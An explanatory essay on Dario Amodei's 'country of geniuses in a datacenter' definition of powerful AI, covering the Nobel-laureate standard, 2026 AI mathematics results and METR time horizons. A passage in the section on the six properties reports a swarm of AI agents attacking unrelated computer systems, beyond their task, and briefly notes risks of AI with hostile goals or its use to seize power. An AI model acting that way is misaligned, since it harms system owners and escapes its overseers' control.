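# Powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": the definition, the claims built on it, and whether it can be tested

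## What the definition says and where it comes from

"Powerful AI" means an AI system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work alone on projects lasting days or weeks, and run as millions of fast copies. The definition comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about the good that AI could do by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei summed it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and that phrase has been repeated much more widely than the definition. Anthropic used it in a submission to the White House five months after the essay, journalists adopted it, and Amodei kept using it in essays on risk and policy. The conditions behind the phrase changed across these uses, by anything from a single word to half the list.

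### Models, training and copies

Amodei expects powerful AI to resemble today's large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude. A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which an algorithm sets during training. The program repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a very large body of human writing, and after each round the algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Developers then train the model further on examples and rewards until it follows instructions and works through problems.

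When training ends, the weights are saved as a file. Running the model means loading that file onto chips and giving the model something to respond to. Anthropic (2025), in its submission to the White House, projected that by 2027 training one leading model would take clusters of chips drawing about five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Running one session takes a tiny fraction of that, so a company that has finished training can use the same chips to run a great many sessions at once. Each session is a copy of the model, which engineers call an "instance". All the copies have the same weights, but each has its own task and no access to the others' work unless someone connects them.

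An agent is a model that acts through software towards a goal. It runs a command or sends a message, reads what comes back, and decides on the next step, whereas a chatbot answers and waits for the user's next message.

### The six properties

Amodei defines powerful AI by what it can do and leaves open how anyone would build it. It might have a different architecture from current models, or consist of several models working together.

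The first item on his list is that the system is smarter, in "pure intelligence", than a Nobel Prize winner "across most relevant fields", and he names biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It could, for example, prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and produce difficult software from scratch. He explains in a footnote that by intelligence he means a general ability to solve problems in many domains, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity, and that he is leaving aside the dispute over whether intelligence is one thing or several.

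The next item requires the system to have every interface available to a person who works remotely: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and internet access. It can use these to give and take instructions, order materials and direct experiments. Amodei ends the item by requiring more skill at all these tasks than "the most capable humans in the world" have. Read strictly, this is a higher bar than the laureate standard, which covers only most fields and compares the system with a prize winner. A system that out-thought every living mathematician but dealt with suppliers about as well as an average office manager would meet the intelligence requirement but not the interface requirement.

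The system must also work autonomously, though Amodei allows it to come back with questions. A user can give it a task that takes hours, days or weeks, and it does the task as a smart employee would.

Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, has no body, but it can control existing physical tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. He adds that it could design robots for itself, but only "in theory", so the definition does not depend on advances in robotics. Later in the essay he describes a virtual biologist that either operates lab robots or tells people which experiments to run, as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students.

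The fifth property concerns the number of copies and their speed. The chips that trained the model can afterwards run millions of copies of it, which Amodei says matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. The model takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In a footnote, he says this was already roughly the speed of AI systems in 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. Larger models tend to run slower and better chips faster, and the two effects had roughly cancelled out until then. He also says that the physical world or slow software may limit the system.

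Finally, the copies can work independently on unrelated tasks or together as human colleagues do, perhaps with some groups given extra training for particular jobs.

The first four properties describe what one copy can do, and the last two describe a population. "Geniuses" summarises the laureate standard, while "country" makes sense only if there are millions of copies that can organise. None of the properties concerns goals, so copies that cooperate very well on something nobody asked for would still meet the definition. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives a small-scale example, the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group.

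### What the definition was for

Most of *Machines of Loving Grace* forecasts what could happen to health, mental health, poverty, government and work in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI exists. Amodei uses the definition to set the threshold at which that "clock starts counting". He sets aside when, or whether, such a system will arrive, and grants that people could disagree about what it would look like. The forecast is conditional on powerful AI existing, so whether someone accepts that it would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 need not depend on when they expect it to arrive.

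The definition lists such demanding properties because Amodei's forecast depends on them. He argues that AI will speed up biology by doing nearly everything biologists do, including running experiments, which a system could not do without autonomy and control of laboratory equipment. He also argues that many discoveries can proceed in parallel, which requires many researchers. Dropping a property from the definition therefore removes part of the forecast's support.

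Amodei has since been less precise about when the period starts. In his September 2026 essay, he writes that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", and does not mention the arrival of powerful AI. Read literally, this counts from when he wrote the essay, which gives an earlier deadline than the 2024 text unless powerful AI had already arrived. But the line is a passing summary at the start of an essay about slowing AI development, so it is weak evidence that he changed his mind.

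### Why not "AGI"

This kind of milestone is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term whose various definitions centre on matching humans across most cognitive tasks. Amodei says he dislikes the term because he finds it imprecise and thinks it has gathered "sci-fi baggage and hype". He suggests "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" instead.

At the start of the essay, he says the baggage bothers him because talk of uploaded minds and space exploration leads people to take claims about AI less seriously. He also thinks it brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable. He is put off, too, by AI company leaders who discuss the "post-AGI world" as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation.

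His complaint about precision is less convincing. "Powerful" is, if anything, vaguer than "general". Whatever precision the term has comes from the six properties, and it is lost when someone uses the name without them, as Amodei later did. "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" is more descriptive but fits the list badly, because an expert is well below a Nobel laureate and the list includes writing novels, which is neither science nor engineering. Amodei and Anthropic kept using "Powerful AI".

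### How the wording changed

Anthropic submitted its version of the definition to the US government on 6 March 2025, in response to a White House request for ideas on an AI Action Plan. It has four properties instead of six. Intellect now means "matching or exceeding" Nobel Prize winners, so equaling them is enough. It must do so in "most disciplines", where Amodei had written "most relevant fields". This is arguably a stricter requirement, since "relevant" allowed some fields to be excluded, though the examples no longer include writing. The definition still includes the interfaces but no longer requires the system to use them better than the best humans. It also omits copies, speed and cooperation. Anthropic still summarized the definition as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which it described as a "concentration of intellectual capability". Its public summary of the submission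 lists the same four properties and gives an expected arrival of late 2026 or early 2027.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) repeats all six properties almost word for word, but uses them to discuss risks rather than benefits. He asks the reader to imagine being national security adviser to a major state when a literal country of geniuses appears. The country might have hostile goals of its own. Terrorists might use its people as mercenaries, or a dictator or a company might use them to seize power. Even a peaceful country might cause mass unemployment, or change the world so fast that it caused other disruption. The definition allows for these dangers because it never included good intentions. Amodei says the geniuses' motives might range from obedient to alien.

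His thought experiment there is more extreme than the list above it. The country has 50 million people, all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist", whereas the list compares the AI to "a" Nobel Prize winner, and only in most relevant fields. The list also gives a speed of 10 to 100 times that of humans, while the thought experiment gives "hundreds of times" and then, in the same sentence, ten cognitive actions for each of ours. It seems best to treat the list as the definition and the rest as illustration.

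Journalists mostly relied on the illustration and softened it. Fortune (2026) described a country "with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explained the phrase as machines with Nobel-winning genius in numerous sectors. Both describe machines that match Nobel laureates rather than surpass them, as Amodei had written. Fortune also replaced ability with knowledge, which is much easier for a language model to have.

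The list is missing again from Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), which uses "Powerful AI" and the country of geniuses as phrases that readers should already know. Amodei doubles the country's population to 100 million and assigns 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence work and general science. He gives no reason for the new figure. The definition itself is unchanged, since it specifies only "millions".

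Anthropic's *Policy* page, also from 2026, shortens the definition to one sentence about systems "smarter than Nobel Prize winners in many fields" that can work on complex, novel scientific problems for days or weeks at a time. It returns to "smarter than", which is stricter than the 2025 wording. But "many" is weaker than "most", because a system could outperform laureates in a dozen fields while falling short of them in a hundred others. Anthropic probably meant the sentence as a description for general readers and not as a test, but visitors to the company's website will find this version.

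| Property | Amodei, October 2024 (repeated January 2026) | Anthropic, March 2025 | Anthropic, policy page, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellect | Smarter than a laureate in "most relevant fields" | "Matching or exceeding" laureates in "most disciplines" | Smarter than laureates in "many fields" |
| Interfaces | All those of a remote worker, with more skill than the best humans | All those of a digital worker, no skill level given | Not mentioned |
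| Autonomy | Tasks of hours, days or weeks | Hours, days "or even weeks" | Days or weeks, on novel scientific problems |
| Physical tools | Existing tools, robots, lab equipment | Lab equipment, robots, manufacturing tools | Not mentioned |
| Copies and speed | Millions, at 10 to 100 times human speed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Cooperation | Copies work alone or together | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

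These differences could decide whether the milestone has been reached. Suppose a company had a system that equalled Nobel laureates in most disciplines and could do everything else in the 2025 list, but was so expensive that only a handful of copies could run, at about human speed. It would fully meet the March 2025 wording but fail the October 2024 wording on intellect, number of copies and speed. The 2024 text is the better standard, because the forecast of benefits depends on it and because Amodei repeated it in full in 2026.

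Amodei's most recent use of the term is even looser. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) refers to a world with a sizable number of actors "that can build powerful AI", where "powerful AI" could describe the systems that existed that month about as well as future ones.

### Three questions

People who argue about the "country of geniuses" are often arguing about different questions: what a system must do to qualify, what would happen if one qualified, or how anyone could tell whether it had.

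People who agree on the definition, including what counts as a genius and how many copies there are, can still disagree about the consequences. In a LessWrong exchange on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, one participant argued that such a country would "very obviously" go straight into recursive self-improvement, with AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Another replied that a system robustly smarter than humans would see the danger of building something much smarter than itself, and would wait until it knew how to control the result. In 2024, Amodei thought powerful AI would probably help to build better AI, but with less effect than people imagine, because things other than intelligence would come to limit progress.

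Detection is harder, and the definition gives little help with it. An outsider with access to the datacenter could count copies and time their output, but there is no such measure for "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner". Amodei names no judge and no sample of fields, and he gives theorems, novels and codebases as examples without setting a pass mark. He also wrote in January 2026 that even if powerful AI was only one or two years away in a technical sense, many of its effects on society might take a few years longer. If so, the country of geniuses could exist for some time while death rates and growth figures looked much as they had before, and anyone trying to recognise it would have only the systems' own work to judge by.

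## Nobel laureates as the measure of intellect

Amodei requires that the system be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which can mean at least three things. It could mean that the system reasons better, so that it solves hard problems more often than a laureate when both have the same problem and all the background it needs. It could mean that the system has more expert knowledge and applies it better, for example in immunology compared with a laureate in medicine. Or it could mean that the system can make the kind of discoveries for which people win the prize.

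A person can have one of these without the others. A teenager with a gold medal from the International Mathematical Olympiad can out-reason many professors on an exam without having discovered anything. A hospital physician may well know more medicine than a laureate who spent thirty years studying one enzyme.

Amodei's wording leaves it unclear whether he means reasoning, creativity or achievement. "Pure intelligence" sounds like reasoning, but he counts creativity as part of intelligence, and his examples (proofs of unsolved theorems, very good novels) are finished achievements. His forecast, though, depends on discovery. He thinks about one major discovery a year drives over half of progress in biology, and that such discoveries would come at least ten times faster with many more talented, creative researchers. A system that answered every question correctly but never made a major discovery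 would not produce that speedup.

### What a prize is evidence of

The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, in *Scientific Elite* (1977), studied the 92 laureates who had done their prizewinning work in the United States by 1972. Forty-eight of them had worked under an older laureate as students, postdocs or junior collaborators. This is partly selection, since ambitious students look for the best laboratories, which can choose among them, and partly training. The laureates Zuckerman interviewed thought that working with their masters had given them standards for good work and a sense of which problems were worth pursuing, but not many facts.

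Reputation also matters. Robert Merton used Zuckerman's interviews in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) to argue that scientists who already have credit get a disproportionate share of it. When a famous scientist and an unknown one write a paper together, readers remember the famous one, who then attracts money and good students. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage. Merton and Zuckerman also wrote about scientists who did work as good as the laureates' and never won. There must be many of them, because at most three people can share a prize. "Laureate level" therefore describes a much larger group than the laureates, and that group has no clear lower boundary.

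The comparison also depends on the stage of a laureate's career. Benjamin Jones and Bruce Weinberg, in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (2011), found that before 1905 about two-thirds of laureates had done their prizewinning work by age 40, and about a fifth by 30. By 2000 hardly anyone did it before 30. One plausible reason is that scientists now have more to learn before they can contribute. If so, laureate-level work depends more on knowledge than the phrase "pure intelligence" implies.

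Winning a Nobel Prize also takes luck. In *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016), Roberta Sinatra and colleagues modelled a paper's impact as the product of two numbers, Q and p. Q stays roughly constant through a scientist's career, while p is drawn at random from a distribution that is the same for everyone. In their data, a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. If the model is right, a Nobel Prize is evidence of both a high Q and at least one very lucky draw of p.

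It is hard to infer the intellect of one copy from what the whole datacenter produces. Committees give the prize for a person's best work, and the best of many attempts depends on how many attempts there are. Millions of copies, each with a lower Q than a laureate's, might still make prizeworthy discoveries quite often if their attempts differed enough. That would be enough to fulfill the forecast, but it would not show that each copy was a genius.

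Amodei takes it as a sign of skill that the same few people often make major discoveries repeatedly. Cumulative advantage would also produce this pattern, at least in part. Sinatra and colleagues' Q does not separate the two explanations, because a well-funded laboratory can stay as constant through a career as talent.

### A bar that no person meets

Only two of the five fields Amodei names are covered by a Nobel Prize. Biologists can win in medicine or chemistry, and novelists can win in literature. Mathematics, programming and engineering have no Nobel of their own, though the physics prize sometimes goes to an engineering invention, as it did in 2000 for Jack Kilby's part in inventing the integrated circuit. For these three fields the reader has to use another award, such as the Abel Prize for mathematics or the Turing Award for computing, and decide whether it marks the same level.

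The phrase "a Nobel Prize winner" is also ambiguous. It could mean one particular laureate, or a different person for each field who won the top award in it. A single laureate is easy to surpass in most fields, because someone who won for chemistry is probably ordinary at programming, pure mathematics and fiction. A system with the ability of a competent professional in everything would beat her in nearly every field and lose only in chemistry. Amodei must mean the second, harder comparison, or the word "genius" would be out of place. But that standard combines the abilities of many people, and no one has ever met it, including Marie Curie, who won in only two fields, physics and chemistry.

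Laureates' work outside their own subject shows that the prize is a poor measure of general ability. Linus Pauling won the chemistry prize in 1954 and later promoted high doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer, which trials at the Mayo Clinic did not support.

Scientists specialise more narrowly than the names of the prizes suggest. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 research problems from specialists across theoretical physics, and they doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. Their three sample problems concern black strings, electron systems and fluid flow, and a specialist in one would probably not know the terminology of the other two. So a system could work across more of physics than any laureate and still be worse than each laureate in that laureate's own specialty. Whether it had surpassed laureates in physics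 would then depend on whether physics counts as one field or many. The word "most" in the definition has the same problem, since it also depends on how fields are counted.

### "A country of yes-men on servers"

The best-known objection to the laureate standard comes from Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. In *The Einstein AI model*, published in March 2025, he predicted that current methods would produce "a country of yes-men on servers". He argued from his own career. He had been a straight-A student who could guess exam questions in advance, got into a top French engineering school and was later accepted by MIT for a PhD. As a doctoral student, he found that he was a mediocre researcher. He could not invent ideas that were not already in a book, apart from useless variations on known theories, and he found it hard to question what he had learned.

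Wolf thinks the crucial skill for scientific genius is asking a question that the textbooks discourage, as Copernicus did about the sun and Einstein did about the speed of light. He thinks people are wrong to imagine Einstein as a scaled-up good student. The tests that AI companies prized at the time consisted of very hard questions with definite answers that somebody already knew. Wolf had excelled at exams of this kind himself, so he did not take high scores on these tests as a sign of scientific genius.

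He agrees with Amodei that rare breakthroughs, perhaps one or two a year, account for most scientific progress, and he also uses the gene-editing technique CRISPR as an example. Biologists first noticed the CRISPR sequences in bacteria in the 1980s and later worked out that they belong to an immune system, but Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier didn't propose using that system to edit genes until 2012. But he denies that models trained to give expected answers will have ideas of that kind.

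The term "yes-men" combines two complaints, that the models are too agreeable to contradict accepted opinion and that they do not come up with questions of their own. Wolf suggested testing for both by checking whether a model could challenge its own training data, take bold counterfactual approaches, make general proposals from tiny hints, and ask non-obvious questions that open new lines of research. One way would be to take a recent discovery that the model had not seen and check whether the model started asking the right questions.

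He also anticipated part of what happened next. He was fairly sure that AI would soon produce at least one mathematical proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' versions, but said this would not count. He compared it to a brilliant move in Go, which solves a problem the rules already define. Fortune (2025) reported that he made the same argument that June, saying that inventing a game as complex as Go is harder than mastering it. For him, the mathematical equivalent of inventing Go was connecting unrelated fields in a way that opens up a new area of research.

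### What AI did in 2026, and what people did

By December 2026 AI had settled several questions to which nobody knew the answer.

One was the invariant subspace problem. In finite dimensions, a matrix of complex numbers always maps at least one line into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space similarly maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. The answer is no. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that an internal Anthropic model found the counterexample, in a five-page paper signed by Claude. People had posed the problem, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

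Another was the exponent of matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations, and decades of human work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Many researchers expected the minimum to be 2. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026), Andreas Maier reports that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 2.25. The AI supplied a faster method and a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. Outside researchers re-proved the part about the faster method.

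The division of labour is less clear for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The proof came to 17 million lines, probably more than people have ever written in Lean, and by the next day independent mathematicians had run it successfully through several proof checkers. Claude must have written nearly all of that code, but it is unclear who contributed which ideas. In *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Yates (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he discovered the proof "working with Claude". Yates adds that human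 experts still had to make sure that the theorem proved in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis.

Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but not why, because nobody has a version of the proof that a person could read. Romero (2026) recounts in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to write one passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

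In theoretical physics the tasks were more modest, and the division of labour between physicists and AI was much clearer. Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for the hardest problems they could supply with checkable, unpublished answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The physicists chose the problems, worked out the answers and rewrote the questions so that each had a numerical answer. The AI agents then worked alone, without hints. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with internet access, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of under $3 each.

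In one problem, the agent has to calculate the "Page time", a quantity from the theory of black holes, for a black string in four dimensions. It must find a published paper that treats a similar problem in five dimensions, rework the equations for four, and solve them numerically, taking care near points where they break down. One of the paper's authors needed about a day. Astra adapted the five-dimensional formulas, but two weaker models used them unchanged, which is the kind of mistake that Wolf's good student would make.

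On several other problems that Astra at first seemed to have failed, inspection showed that its solutions were right and the experts' were wrong. This is good evidence of accuracy but weak evidence about agreeableness, because Astra had not seen the experts' answers and so could not have deferred to them. Without internet access, it wrongly rejected two problems as impossible, which is not how an overly agreeable model would behave.

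AI has improved remarkably quickly. In February 2025, a month before Wolf's post, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* that AI did not solve most of their research-level problems, and they judged the best models to be of limited use to researchers. The two collections contain different problems, so the scores are not directly comparable, but that description no longer fits the models of late 2026.

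### How much of Wolf's objection survives

Wolf wrote that language models had not generated new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, and were mostly filling gaps between things people already knew. This was a defensible description of early 2025, but it has not held as a limit on the technology. The mediocre researcher Wolf describes, who can only produce useless variations on known theories, could not have settled the invariant subspace problem. Judged on reasoning alone, the best systems now outperform laureate-level mathematicians on at least some of the problems those mathematicians cared about most.

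The matrix multiplication result also counts against the charge of excessive agreeableness. A model that had learned the literature would have learned to expect the answer to be 2, and a system unable to depart from that expectation would not have proved otherwise. But this is only partial evidence, because contradicting experts in mathematics takes no courage once the proof is finished. Copernicus had no comparable proof, and neither does a biologist with an unpopular hypothesis and two years of experiments still to run.

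The complaint about questions still stands after these results, because people posed all of these problems, some more than a century ago. The Riemann proof might contain the sort of link between distant fields that Wolf had in mind, but mathematicians can't use it to start a new area of research while it remains unreadable.

Chandra and colleagues make a similar complaint about physics, even though the AI they tested solved almost every problem they gave it. They point out that a theoretical physicist must first have a theory of some part of the world, then find a good question about it, and then turn that question into a calculation. Their test begins only after these steps. AI agents had made no notable breakthrough of their own in theoretical physics, which the physicists attribute to a lack of "taste". When asked for new problems, agents dwell on details that people find uninteresting.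 When a problem proves too hard, they are also poor at switching, as a good researcher would, to an easier one that is equally interesting. Zuckerman's laureates said they had learned something similar to this taste from their masters.

This is testimony, and the physicists say that they cannot quantify it and that colleagues may have had other experiences. Better tests are only beginning to appear. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, has 63 problems in which a model must derive published results and 43 in which it must work out what follows when the theoretical conditions change. Its rationale is that a problem can be as hard as research without testing the ability to extend a theory. But even in the second group, people specify what has changed. None of these benchmarks yet lets a model choose its own research questions and scores it on them.

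### Problem choice and uneven ability

A system that could solve any well-posed problem but had no sense of which problems are worth solving would meet the laureate standard, if that standard is about reasoning. Taken literally, the rest of Amodei's definition would not exclude it either, since powerful AI is "given" its tasks and may ask for clarification. The system would transform mathematics, which has many famous open problems, but it would do less for biology, where finding a precise question is often most of the work. It would also depend on people for its questions, and they could not supply enough good ones to keep millions of fast copies busy.

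This system may be hard to build, because solving a hard problem involves choosing which smaller problems to work on. Anyone trying to prove a famous conjecture has to decide which intermediate statements to attempt, which to abandon and when to change approach. A system with no judgement about questions would fail long before it completed the proof. The invariant subspace result therefore suggests that at least one model has a good deal of this judgement in mathematics, where it can quickly find out whether an intermediate step works. It is less clear whether the same judgement carries over to choosing a research programme in immunology, where feedback may take years.

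Laureates' impressions of AI do not settle whether it meets this standard. Michael Levitt, a 2013 chemistry laureate, says in *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?* (Grove, 2026) that he has been "completely blown away in the past year" by AI, which he had previously rated as a junior research assistant. But laureates who use AI in their own research normally set its tasks, so they mostly see it doing what it does best.

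Problem choice is one example of a more general difficulty: AI systems have very uneven abilities by human standards. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, quotes Nick Bostrom's remark that calculators beat people at arithmetic and chess programs beat them at chess, but that the distinctive issues arise only with machines general enough to substitute for humans across the board. Today's models are far broader than a chess program, but a model that excels at one part of a scientist's job may still not be competent at another. In people, these abilities usually go together well enough that a prize for one discovery is some evidence of the rest, but that inference is unsafe for AI.

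Amodei replies briefly in a footnote to a passage about coding in his January 2026 essay. He grants that models do not have the same strengths and weaknesses as people. But he thinks they are improving "fairly uniformly along every dimension", so their uneven abilities "may not ultimately matter".

The reply is reasonable about the long run, since if every ability improves at a similar rate, the weakest will eventually pass laureate level too. But it doesn't help predict when, because that depends on how far behind the weakest ability started. If choosing problems lags three years behind calculating, a system could match the best physicists' calculations in 2026 but not their choice of problems until 2029, even with perfectly uniform progress. Three years is a large error for a forecast that places the arrival of powerful AI within a window of a few months.

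Uniform progress is also hard to confirm for abilities that nobody measures. Researchers can plot scores on physics calculations over time, and *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that the leading benchmarks are close to saturation. They have no equivalent scores for taste. The definition requires laureate-level ability only in most fields, so a system could write poor novels and still qualify. It allows much less unevenness within a field. A biologist who designs excellent experiments but chooses unimportant questions is not working at laureate level.

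### Aiming for a prize

If the discovery reading is what matters, an obvious test is to wait for an AI to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed this as a goal for the field in 2016 and developed it in *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021). He wants researchers to build, by 2050, a highly autonomous AI scientist that makes major discoveries, some of them worthy of a Nobel Prize. He also wants its science to be indistinguishable in quality from that of the best human scientists, a condition that recalls Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's.

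Kitano argues that scientists value taste in choosing questions because they have the time and money to pursue only a few. A machine that could generate and test hypotheses on an enormous scale could explore even those that look unpromising, so choosing well would matter less. This works best in fields such as mathematics and software, where testing a bad idea takes only a little computing time. In medicine a test can take years of laboratory work, so AI scientists there would have to choose carefully for the same reason people do.

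His challenge sets a stricter standard for achievement than Amodei's definition but requires less breadth. An AI that made one great discovery in cell biology and could do nothing else might meet it.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a much nearer-term prediction in a lecture at Oxford on 20 May 2026. In the text he published a few days later in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026), he predicts that in April 2027 a team of humans and an AI system will "make a discovery that will subsequently get a Nobel Prize". Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Will Help Make a Nobel Prize-Winning Discovery Within a Year*, drawing on The Guardian, gave the deadline as within 12 months, which is about right, but omitted the word "subsequently", which places the prize after the discovery.

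Clark's prediction could come true with AI far less capable than the laureate standard requires. The people on the team could choose the problem, design the experiments and recognise what the result meant, while the AI did one indispensable part. AI had arguably done this already by 2024, when part of that year's chemistry prize went to the makers of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Clark also predicts that AI systems will be able to design their own successors autonomously by December 2028, and that prediction corresponds better to powerful AI.

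Even if an AI made the discovery, a Nobel committee would give the prize to people, because its rules don't provide for a machine to win, and it might take a long time to do so. Santo Fortunato and colleagues calculated in *Growing Time Lag Threatens Nobels* (2014) that since 1985 about 60% of physics prizes, and around half of those in chemistry and medicine, had come more than twenty years after the discovery. At that pace, a discovery made in April 2027 could easily go without a prize until the late 2040s.

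## Working alone for days or weeks

Amodei sets a lower standard for autonomy than for intellect. Powerful AI only has to carry out tasks that may take hours, days or weeks "in the way a smart employee would".

Much of what smart employees do is hard to specify. Suppose a manager asks one to find out why customers are leaving. She decides which records matter, notices when a figure can't be right, drops unproductive lines of inquiry and reports useful findings two weeks later. An AI system could be able to keep working on this task for two weeks but lack the judgement to do it well.

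It is also unclear whether Amodei means human time or the AI's own working time. A copy running at 10 to 100 times human speed would finish in one week a task that takes a person between ten weeks and about two years. His comparison with an employee suggests that he means human time, as does a footnote to his January 2026 essay, where he measures progress by how many "human hours of work" an AI can do. This reading is easier for an AI to satisfy, and human time is also what researchers have measured.

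### Using a computer like a remote worker

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and called it the world's best model at operating a computer. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of jobs in ordinary computer software, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The benchmark gives partial credit, so Astra did not necessarily finish 72.6% of the jobs. On AutomationBench, a test of professional work, Astra scored 41.4%, up from Sol's 18.1%.

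The interface clause requires more skill than the best humans have, and none of these benchmarks compares the model with such people. A score of 41.4% suggests the model is still some way below that level, though the score more than doubled from one model to the next. The benchmarks also omit much of what Amodei lists, such as ordering materials and directing experiments.

Astra comes closer to the definition in how it asks for clarification. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it can send the user a question and continue with work that does not depend on the answer. If no answer comes, it makes sensible assumptions about minor points but waits before making a consequential decision.

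Long tasks also require memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long job may fill the window many times. When it filled, earlier systems summarised the work and continued from the summary, which could omit details such as why an attempted repair had failed. Astra can keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out.

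### Measuring tasks in human hours

The usual measure of autonomy is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a stated reliability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the current method and results.

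METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear goal and a program that can grade the result. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as possible under much the same conditions as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. According to a review of the original study on the blog emptysqua.re, participants earned extra for speed or success and had a limit of eight hours.

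METR next runs the AI model as an agent and has it attempt each task six times. Programs and human reviewers check the runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance of success is one half.

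The result describes how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model can keep working. METR warns against confusing the two, since AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* confuses them when it reports METR's finding for Claude Mythos Preview as the ability to "work for" at least 16 hours.

Completing many short tasks in a row also does not give a model a long horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task, as METR uses the term, is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

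### Why the 80% horizon is much shorter

METR finds the 80% horizon from the same curve, at the task length where P equals 0.8. There, (t/h)^b equals one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b). If b were large, the success rate would drop sharply just beyond a certain task length, and the two horizons would be close together.

In practice the curve is quite flat. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a series of LessWrong comments, gives GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5's horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of almost 11. These ratios correspond to b values of about 0.8 and 0.6.

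The curve is flat because the time a person needs for a task only roughly predicts whether an AI will succeed at it. On METR's tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate reaches 80% only on tasks so short that there are few it always fails.

A flat curve also means the model has some chance of completing much longer tasks. Opus 4.5's curve would give the model about a 22% chance on a 40-hour task. The same curve would put its 99% horizon at about seven seconds, which is not a credible figure. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them properly.

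Reliability matters more when no one can recognise a failure. If a program can grade the work, a user can run the agent several times and keep a successful attempt, unless the agent always fails at the task. A manager who cannot tell a good report from a bad one does not have this option, and so would want an employee who was right far more than half the time.

### From two seconds to a working week

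The original study covered twelve models. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for the oldest, GPT-2 (2019), to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025). This is a 1,500-fold increase, or between ten and eleven doublings in six years, which gives METR's headline figure of one doubling about every seven months.

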